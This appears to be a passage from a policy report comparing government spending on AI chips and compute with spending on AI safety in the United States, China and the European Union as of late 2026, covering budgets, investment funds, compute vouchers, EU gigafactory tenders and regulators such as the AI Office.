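The US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a settled budget. A temporary law funded the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

The House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that covers NIST, with only Republicans voting for it. The bill would provide $725.4 million for the agency's laboratories, down from $843.9 million in 2026. Funding for the testing centre could still grow, but other laboratory work would then have to be cut further. Senate Republicans released their own draft on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations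 Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and NSF as a way to strengthen American competitiveness.

Another temporary extension was the most likely next step. In late November the administration reportedly favoured one lasting until 31 March 2027, while some Democrats wanted it to end in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so some of them had a reason to wait until then.

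An extension would hurt the testing centre more than the chip programmes. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that most programmes would continue at 2026 rates, and that increases would need a specific exception. The White House had asked for exceptions for defence, its Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires, among other things. Unless the centre also gets an exception, its budget will stay near $10 million, even if many people in Washington support an increase. Without an extension, the government would shut down and the centre might have to send staff home.

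The chip subsidies are larger than the testing centre's budget and much better protected, because the centre needs new funding every year. Congress appropriated the factory money in advance in 2022, and Commerce can keep paying companies as they reach their milestones. The tax credit needs no annual vote.

### Safety research and export controls

Other agencies besides NIST fund safety work, but their spending on it is difficult to measure. NSF pays for university research on making AI systems more reliable, but the House Science Committee's summary lists NSF's AI spending as a single figure of $655.2 million. If 2% of that went to safety research, it would come to $13 million, more than the testing centre's whole budget. At 5%, it would be $33 million.

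In June the House Science Committee also approved several bills that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws and have NSF help train people to build trustworthy systems. The bills will have no effect until Congress passes and funds them.

The draft for 2027 would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about forty times the testing centre's funding. The safety total excludes this money, which covers controls on many technologies besides AI chips.

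The Commerce Department funds both the officials who process export licences and those who stop smuggling, so a large export-control budget does not show that the government is keeping chips from a rival. Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. In November the department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

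### The size of the gap

The Commerce Department signed its first final factory award in September 2024 and had paid $13.1 billion by April 2026, or almost $8 billion a year. That is nearly 800 times the testing centre's funding of about $10 million a year.

That figure depends heavily on which spending one counts. If only a tenth of the factory money is for AI chips, and safety spending includes all $55 million of NIST's AI work and 5% of NSF's AI research (about $88 million altogether), the ratio drops to around 9 to 1. Both assumptions are deliberately favourable to the safety side, and the second counts a good deal of ordinary measurement research as safety work.

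Neither ratio includes the tax credit. If the credit costs about $62 billion over ten years, it adds roughly $6 billion a year for chips in general and widens the gap at both ends of the range.

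## China: state investment funds, local compute subsidies and safety by regulation

The American testing centre has a published budget that can be compared with the chip subsidies. China has no such centre, and most of its safety work is done by regulators and by research institutes that also have other jobs. The central government supports chips and AI largely by buying shares through investment funds, and cities and provinces pay for much of the rest. Any ratio of safety spending to subsidies would therefore be guesswork for China, but the published figures show how the support works and which parts of it are likely to be large.

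### Funds that buy shares

The main chip fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Fortune (2024) reported that this was almost as much as the first two phases combined, and suggested that American efforts to hold back China's chip industry were one reason for the increase.

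Registered capital is the amount that shareholders have undertaken to pay in, so it is closer to an award than to a disbursement. It is also debatable how much of it is public money. Che, in the South China Morning Post, counted 19 shareholders, led by the Ministry of Finance with 17%, or about 58 billion yuan ($8 billion). The others include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The state controls the banks, but their investments do not pass through its budget. Public money in the third phase comes to $8 billion if only the ministry's stake counts, and to $47.5 billion if every shareholder's does, which is more than the $39 billion that Congress appropriated for American chip factories.

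Neither figure measures the subsidy, because the fund receives shares in return for its money. The subsidy could range from close to nothing, for a successful company with other offers of investment, to most of the money, for a toolmaker that nobody else would finance.

The third phase made its first commitments, about 160 billion yuan ($21.9 billion), around the start of 2025, according to Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3*. The earlier phases concentrated on building factories. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes a shift towards chip packaging, manufacturing equipment, materials and computing chips. Money for equipment takes a long time to affect AI because toolmakers must first succeed and chip factories must then install their machines.

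A second national fund invests in AI companies. The Big Fund's third phase launched it in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official announced that the AI fund had invested in a batch of projects (Caixin, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026). He named neither the recipients nor the sums, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the fund had invested in its first 21 months.

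The Big Fund launched the AI fund, so adding the two may count some of the money twice. Their combined capital is between 344 billion yuan, if all of the AI fund's capital came from the Big Fund, and 404 billion, if none of it did.

The distinction between chip funds and AI funds is also becoming less clear. In March 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Big Fund had backed Galbot, which makes humanoid robots. Two months later the fund was in talks to lead the first outside funding round of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Stratégiai befektetés a DeepSeekbe* (2026). It had not publicly backed a Chinese developer of large language models before. The round came to nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions took part alongside private technology investors. DeepSeek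 might well have raised the money without the state-backed investors.

Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that all such funds together have committed hundreds of billions of yuan of state money to AI ventures in about eighteen months. Part of this replaces lost foreign investment. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 and in roughly 20% in 2023, so AI companies have gained less overall than the state's commitments suggest. Wang also says that money is arriving faster than the industry can absorb it, and cites about 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered in two years. She thinks the policy may be meant to work this way, since Beijing financed solar panels and electric cars similarly.

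### Vouchers for computing time

Local governments subsidise compute mostly through vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting computing time from a data centre. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for these vouchers in July 2025 and covers up to 30% of the rent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). It added 300 million yuan for companies that pay to use someone else's AI model and 100 million yuan for buying training data. The compute vouchers are worth about $84 million, slightly more than the US National Science Foundation requested for its Texas computing facility.

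A compute voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), a study by the American think tank FPRI. That would buy four to six of Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips at their release price. A voucher can help a start-up adapt a model or run one for its customers, but it is too small to pay for training a frontier model.

Many other places have similar schemes. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and pays up to half of the rent, according to SCMP's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. Langfang, a city near Beijing, drafted a much smaller scheme in September 2026. It would spend up to 10 million yuan a year on compute vouchers and another 6 million on tokens (the units in which companies buy the output of AI models) and data (SMM, 2026). In October, Jiangsu province introduced vouchers for tokens, training data and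 models, according to *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026).

China's local governments are partly competing with one another. CSET's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, a translation of one Shenzhen district's subsidy rules, comes with a note that localities often offer such terms to attract companies from elsewhere. When a start-up moves from one city to another for a voucher, the new city spends public money without increasing the country's total AI development.

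### Cheaper electricity for data centres

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half. The provinces included Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and the discount applied only to centres that ran on Chinese chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Financial Times story relied on unnamed sources, as China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power* notes, so it is weaker evidence than a published tariff.

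Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that the electricity discount came after Beijing barred companies from buying certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. Those chips do more work per unit of electricity than most Chinese ones, and companies complained about the extra power costs. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, read the subsidy as an attempt to use cheap and plentiful power to make up for a lack of advanced chips.

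Much of this money may therefore only offset a cost that another government policy created. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same work, halving the price of power just returns the developer's electricity bill to what it was before the ban, although Chinese chipmakers gain a customer.

The electricity discounts could still be worth much more than the vouchers. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year at a normal price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour would have an annual bill of 438 million yuan, and a 50% discount would save it 219 million. Three such centres would together save more in one year than Shanghai set aside for all its compute vouchers.

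### AI Plus and the national computing network

"AI Plus" is China's programme to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. It first appeared in the premier's annual report for 2024, and a detailed policy followed in August 2025. The programme covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Examples include AI assistants for teachers, AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics and systems that help balance the power grid.

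AI Plus has no single published budget. It sets out what ministries and local governments should promote, and much of the money comes from their own schemes. Shanghai, for instance, offers up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for projects that put AI into machine tools and robots, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). The city had earlier promised makers of humanoid and other robots a bonus of up to 5% of the contract value once sales or rentals reached a certain scale.

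Officials often quote much bigger numbers for the AI sector, such as the industry ministry's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2025. These are estimates of the industry's size, not of state spending.

The government also wants to join the country's data centres into one network, so that users in one province can draw on spare capacity in another. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes this as an effort that will take decades. If it works, it could raise the supply of usable compute without new chips, because some existing centres are partly idle while companies elsewhere are short of capacity.

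### Why any total is uncertain

| Support | Published size | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Registered capital, with about 160 billion committed by early 2025 |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan | January 2025 | Some invested by October 2026, amount undisclosed |
| Shanghai vouchers | 1 billion yuan | July 2025 | Announced allocation |
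| Langfang vouchers | At least 16 million yuan a year | September 2026 | Draft |
| Cheaper electricity | Up to half the bill | November 2025 | Reported as in force, total unknown |
| AI Plus | None | August 2025 | Policy instruction |

The vouchers are probably not the main source of error. If each of China's roughly 300 prefecture-level cities spent 16 million yuan a year, as Langfang plans to, the annual total would be 4.8 billion yuan, or about $700 million. Five years at that rate would equal only 7% of the Big Fund's capital, though this estimate is crude and the richest cities spend far more.

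Local investment funds are harder to total. Shanghai has its own AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan. The city also runs funds that invest in other funds, and in January 2026 three of these planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 smaller funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Only six of the 17 were for AI. The total drawn from this announcement therefore varies widely depending on whether one counts only the city's money or the funds' combined size, and whether one includes all sectors or just AI. Some of the remaining capital may come from other state investors, in which case it is neither private nor new.

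Other support has no published amount. In 2024 the city of Beijing promised to help companies buy Chinese-made AI chips but did not disclose how much it would spend, as SCMP's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* reported. The table also omits the below-market loans on which Chinese industrial policy relies heavily. A total built from published programmes therefore probably understates loans and electricity and overstates funds, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

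Despite these gaps, RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) predicts that state support will speed up Chinese AI, especially through research, talent and subsidised compute, but it attributes most of the progress so far to private companies. It also finds waste, including poor allocation of AI chips among companies, and argues that even massive state support cannot easily overcome the limits that export controls place on compute.

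### What the five-year plan promises

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. Five-year plans set priorities for ministries and local governments, which then draw up budgets and rules. The sections on AI contain many commitments but no funding amounts for them.

China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, commits the government to using "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other technologies. The government wants high-performance AI chips and the software to run them. It also plans to buy more Chinese-developed products and raise the tax deduction for company research, which would support chipmakers without a new fund.

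The plan's compute measures cover national clusters of data centres, central monitoring and scheduling of capacity, and lower costs for small companies. Very large AI clusters are still at the feasibility study stage. The plan also briefly mentions exploring "pathways towards general AI". According to AI Safety China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI, this is the first major national policy document to use the term since a brief mention in 2023. The Chinese phrase, according to the newsletter, is looser than the English "AGI" and implies no timetable.

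The plan covers safety at greater length than the previous one, which mentioned it only briefly. The government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system, and to build up monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also wants more research on interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs. But the only specific abuses listed in the chapter on AI governance are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The government also promises a system for evaluating what models can do, but this appears in the section on improving them, so it may turn out to be a performance benchmark with little bearing on danger.

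### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. Until then it had been unclear who would represent China in the national institutes' joint work, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the Association as an attempt to take part in it.

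The Association is a network of existing bodies. Tsinghua University is its centre, and the Association's phone number and address are both there, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Under this arrangement, the government did not have to choose among several institutions that wanted the job.

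The Association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in its early days, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its leaders claim government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the Association's exact relationship with the government. Its main task is to speak for China abroad, and it also advises the government.

The British and American institutes are new government bodies that test models themselves. The Association does no testing of its own, and its structure is closer to that of the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, which also link existing organisations. Like the early British institute, and more than the French or Indian ones, it concentrates on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped to build the Association, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans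 would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about such systems.

Several members run their own model evaluations, and a separate institute in Beijing seems to do so too, so the lack of a budget does not mean that China spends nothing on testing. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' tests is sometimes unclear. Some of the same institutions also develop AI, so their budgets would need to be split by task before any of the money could count as safety spending.

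The China Center for Information Industry Development, part of the industry ministry's network, is an unusual member because it has little record in AI safety. It leads the coordination of more than twenty organisations, including the chip industry's trade association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to represent development interests and balance the safety specialists.

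### Registration, content rules and dangerous capabilities

China regulated AI earlier than most countries, and its rules apply to companies whether or not any institute tests their models. It issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and rules requiring clear labels on deepfakes in 2022. Since 2023, providers of generative AI have had to carry out security assessments. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also keeps a register of algorithms. It held more than 3,000 entries by 2024 according to Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

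Chinese providers have a legal duty to assess their products, while the British and American institutes depend on voluntary access. But Singer and colleagues found that the 2023 assessments focus on preventing politically sensitive content, and that "content security" was the government's immediate priority when it began to write such rules.

A content test checks whether a chatbot will produce text that the Communist Party forbids, while a capability test of the British or American kind looks for dangerous skills. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics may still be very good at hacking. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse in translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for both. Some institutions run both kinds of test. Members of the Association, for example, have tested models for outputs that might harm the national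 image and for advice on dangerous chemicals.

Spending on political content rules counts as neither safety nor acceleration, so it belongs in the third column. Counting the internet regulator's whole budget as safety would make China look like one of the world's biggest spenders on AI safety, mostly because of censorship. Leaving the budget out entirely would slightly understate safety spending, because rules on deepfakes and fraud address real harms. The register could also be useful later, because the government could add capability tests to an existing procedure if it decided to require them before release.

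### The Governance Framework and research grants

The clearest official treatment of catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies first published in September 2024. A second version followed a year later. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Carnegie analysis, the Framework covers subjects including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the spread of open-source models, and loss of control. Much the same concerns led Britain and the United States to set up their institutes. The Framework is guidance, however, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. Seventeen Chinese companies had also endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments by early 2025.

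The state pays for some safety research, but the amount is hard to determine. The five-year plan lists interpretability and "AI data governance and security" among its research priorities, in the same item as high-performance AI chips and without a budget for either. Chinese scientists have published more work on AI safety in recent years, including SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that check, among other things, whether a model will help with weapons and cyberattacks, but the growth in publications doesn't show who paid for the work.

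Shanghai's measures of July 2025 offer up to 20 million yuan for shared technical platforms, including ones for security governance and for testing. The same item offers up to 500 million yuan over three to five years to leading researchers who set up new AI institutes. Comparing these amounts understates the support for safety because a testing platform costs less to run than a whole institute, but it also overstates that support because some of the platforms have nothing to do with safety.

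### The official doctrine and the record

The Chinese government holds that it can meet both commitments. "Ensuring both development and security" is a core principle of the five-year plan, which applies it to the whole economy. The reasoning is that growth gives a country the means to protect itself, and that growth needs stable conditions. But the plan also makes economic development the "central task", which puts it slightly ahead of security.

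The first draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was restrictive, but the final version, published that July, called for equal emphasis on development and security. Singer and colleagues connect the change with the party's wish to revive growth after the Covid-19 lockdowns. Growth evidently mattered enough to soften even political controls, which the party takes very seriously. Rules on dangerous capabilities have fewer powerful supporters and would probably be weakened at least as easily if they conflicted with growth, though this is an inference from a single case.

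Concordia AI reads the plan more favourably. In its newsletter, it sees a real rise in the status of AI safety and notes that the wording on monitoring and emergency response closely follows remarks Xi Jinping made in April 2025. It also thinks a five-year document can sensibly describe general mechanisms without specifying the risks. But it finds mostly continuity with earlier policy and does not expect a comprehensive AI law soon.

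Singer and colleagues were more sceptical in June 2025. They thought that Beijing backed the Association largely to gain a voice in international discussions, and that the Association had not yet led to rigorous domestic safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models. They accepted that its leading scientists were sincerely worried. Their paper predates the second Framework and the five-year plan, so it may understate the government's current interest.

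Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German think tank MERICS, warns that China's full embrace of AI does not guarantee success. One reason is the rivalry between localities that CSET describes, in which some of the money only moves companies from one place to another. If the subsidies are that inefficient, they put less pressure on safety work than their size suggests.

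A binding test for dangerous capabilities before release would be good evidence for the official doctrine, because it would slow Chinese developers down. The March 2026 plan strengthens registration and security assessment in general terms but does not mention such a test.

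## European Union: public computing centres beside a regulator

Like China, the EU does most of its safety work through law, but its rules, unlike China's, cover dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. An office in Brussels can fine developers who break them. The EU's acceleration efforts are harder to assess because it controls little of the public money in Europe and relies on national governments and companies to finance most of its plans.

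### The Chips Act of 2023

The EU adopted its Chips Act in September 2023 and promoted it as a €43 billion package of public and private investment. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) estimates the total at €86 billion and the part the EU manages directly at about €4.5 billion, or 5%. Member states and companies have to provide nearly all the rest.

A single national grant can exceed the EU's whole contribution of €4.5 billion. In 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a Dresden chip factory led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Comparing only the EU's contribution with the $39 billion that Congress appropriated for American factories would therefore greatly understate European subsidies. The Dresden plant will mainly supply car makers and other industrial firms, so its effect on frontier AI will be small.

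The EU wants a 20% share of world chip production by 2030, measured by value. The auditors thought this highly unlikely. In July 2024 the Commission forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, according to EUbusiness's account of the auditors' report. This rise is less than a fifth of the increase needed. European factories would make many more chips, but the world market is growing almost as fast. The comparison is slightly inexact because the forecast covers the whole market, while the Council of the EU describes the target as one for "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors".

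The Commission replied that it had already committed 85% of the act's budget, according to Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors*. That answers concerns about slow spending, but the auditors' main objection was that the Commission has too little money and too few powers to determine the result. They also warned that a few large companies receive most of the funding, so one cancelled project could hurt the whole industry. Three months later, Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had set aside about €10 billion.

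Kroet's *EU needs 'reality check' on flawed microchip strategy* (2025) reported that the auditors wanted the EU to start work on a new strategy at once, after what they called a "reality check". In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Chips Act 2.0. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) explains that the first act concentrated too much on building factories and too little on chip design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The new act is also meant to take more account of AI, since AI-related chips may make up over 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030. If the proposal becomes law, Europe's chip subsidies will be more closely connected to AI.

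Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission presented the proposal together with a Cloud and AI Development Act. The second law would make it easier to build data centres and is supposed to help triple Europe's capacity in five to seven years, or growth of 17% to 25% a year. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both laws. According to Engadget's *The European Union reveals details of its tech sovereignty package*, the Commission also has to settle the financing with national governments and the European Investment Bank. Neither proposal therefore adds to the spending total yet.

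### AI Factories

The EU provides its existing public compute for AI through AI Factories, supercomputing centres that give start-ups, researchers and public bodies computing time and technical help. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, lists 19 of them in 16 countries, with investment of €2.6 billion. That is an average of €137 million per factory, which would buy about 4,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips if none of it were spent on buildings or electricity. EuroHPC JU also lists 13 smaller "antennas", which connect users in other places to a factory.

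Some AI Factories are much larger than the average. The most powerful has 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. That is within the range needed to train a frontier model, but a company would need most of the machine for months to do so. AI Factories divide their time among many users, so they mostly help people adapt models, run them, or train smaller ones.

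### The gigafactory tender

The Commission plans to address this shortage with AI gigafactories, much larger computing centres that private consortia would build and run. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven. The Commission expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The tender has one lot for medium-sized sites and one for large ones.

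| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum processors, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids, as of late November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

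If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay at most €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. Member states are supposed to match both amounts, for a public total of up to €10 billion. Only the EU's first €1 billion is firm. As Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes, the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states have not yet agreed. Even with full national matching, phase one would provide €2 billion of public money, about 7% of the €30 billion headline figure.

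Some of the "national" money may also come from the EU, since the European Commission encourages governments to use EU recovery and cohesion funds for their share. EuroHPC JU and 18 member states would make the public contribution by buying computing time from the finished centres, which gives investors a guaranteed customer. France, for example, has promised to order €100 million of computing time for its public administration, research bodies and hospitals if a site is built there. How much of this counts as a subsidy depends on whether governments need the computing time. Nearly the whole payment is a subsidy if the hours go unused, but the operator gains little more than a guaranteed sale if, say, a hospital would otherwise have rented the same capacity elsewhere at the same price.

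Governments can also help without paying. On 26 November Portugal's cabinet gave the country's planned AI gigafactory bid "national strategic interest" status, which guarantees a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes (roughly 250 megawatts) if the bid wins (ECO, *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica*, 2026). Where developers wait years for a connection, a guaranteed one could be worth more to them than a modest grant, but counts of AI spending will not include it.

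### What happened on 12 November

EuroHPC JU extended the tender's original deadline of 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived. Even if that is accurate, it is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for projects of this size commonly wait until the last days to submit.

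On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. Its notice, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), says member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, called the delay "very regrettable" but confirmed that governments had asked for it, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). On 25 November the Lot 2 deadline was also extended, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says this was to give bidders more time to prepare.

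When the Commission asked for informal proposals for the scheme in 2025, it expected four or five and received 77, for 60 different sites. By November 2026 several consortia were preparing bids. One includes Telefónica, the bank Santander and the Spanish government. The Nordic operator Telia, with Nokia and others, wants to spread a gigafactory over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but remained wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

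Three participants in the application process were more pessimistic. They told the outlet Reporter, whose account the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg summarised, that they doubted enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* adds that operators would have to split their capacity equally between training models and running them, while experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. The public money would also cover only the processors, leaving operators to fund buildings, software, staff and electricity. These are second-hand claims from unnamed people, some of whom have a reason to press for better terms. But they fit Deutsche Telekom's public caution, and they point to a real problem with the Commission's reasoning, because a shortage of large computing centres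 in Europe does not prove that customers exist for seven of them.

Award decisions should follow in 2027, and the winners would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating, so a consortium that signs in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028. In phase one the seven sites together would need at least 220,000 processors, which would cost about $7.5 billion at the price of Nvidia's 2022 flagship. Much of that would probably go to American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but hopes this demand will eventually support European chip designers too.

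The gigafactories could matter more for frontier AI than anything else the EU funds, because each completed site would have enough processors to train a frontier model. Whether anyone trains one there depends on how the operators allocate computing time. The Commission says AI developed at the sites will follow EU standards on safety, among other things, but the tender's main purpose is to increase capacity, so the money counts as acceleration spending.

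### Adoption, and the budget from 2028

The Apply AI strategy, which the Commission adopted in October 2025, promotes the use of AI in industries such as health care, manufacturing and energy, and in public services. The Commission backed it with about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes. This may overlap with the €1 billion from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe that the Commission presented as a milestone in April 2026, so adding the two could count some of the money twice.

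The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034. Together with the research programme Horizon Europe, it would be worth €409 billion, but that money would also pay for defence, space, clean industry, biotechnology and much else, with no binding total for AI. National governments and the European Parliament must first agree on the whole budget, and the gigafactories will compete with every other claim on it. The number of sites could also fall. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that the number depends on available funding and the quality of the bids.

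The European regulator's powers are already law, but most of the money for gigafactories still needs a vote. The American testing centre's funding increase is similarly uncertain because it depends on a budget that Congress has not passed.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the sections of the AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. All developers of such models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also document how their models work, although the Act exempts many free and open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic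 operations.

These duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, while models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

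The British and American institutes have none of these powers over developers. But companies do not need the AI Office's approval to release a new model, and the office would normally intervene only after release. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it.

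In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff in five units. One unit deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance. The other three, which mostly promote AI, cover robotics and research excellence, innovation and policy coordination, and AI for the public good. If staff were spread evenly, about 56 people would work in the two regulatory units. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €8.4 million a year, close to the budget of the American testing centre. This is a rough estimate from the original plan, and the real division of staff could be quite different.

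In 2025 the office also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help with AI safety. Outside specialists would develop tests and help evaluate models for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. This is safety spending in the strictest sense, but the €9 million covers the full term of the contracts, so the annual amount is smaller.

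EU spending on safety research is harder to find because, as Warso and Keseru explain, Horizon Europe has no separate budget line for AI. The label "trustworthy AI" could cover both a project on reliable medical AI and one on preventing a model from deceiving its users, although only the second addresses the dangers that safety institutes study. A reader would have to go through individual grants to tell how much of the research money goes to safety.

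National institutes add somewhat to the EU's capacity, but their costs are also hard to count. France set up its institute, INESIA, at the start of 2025 as a network of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It is not a separate legal entity, and its members pay for much of the work from their own budgets. Those budgets cover far more than AI testing, so counting them in full would greatly overstate French safety spending.

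Even with complete figures, the EU's safety budget would look small beside the cost of a gigafactory. That comparison is less informative in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act makes developers test their own models and pay for the tests. The office needs enough experts to recognise bad work, which takes a much smaller budget than running every evaluation itself. But if its experts cannot keep up with the models, the large fines will not help much, because the office can only punish violations it finds.

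### The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

Warso and Keseru argue that the EU has turned from regulating AI to building it. In 2018 the Commission proposed a legal framework in response to American and Chinese competition. By 2025 it was proposing to amend the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. They attribute the reversal mainly to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which presented regulation as a burden on companies. They also object that funding decisions are much less transparent than legislation, so the public has less chance to influence the direction of policy.

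The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on many "high-risk" systems were due to apply. These are AI systems for sensitive tasks, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the rules for these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

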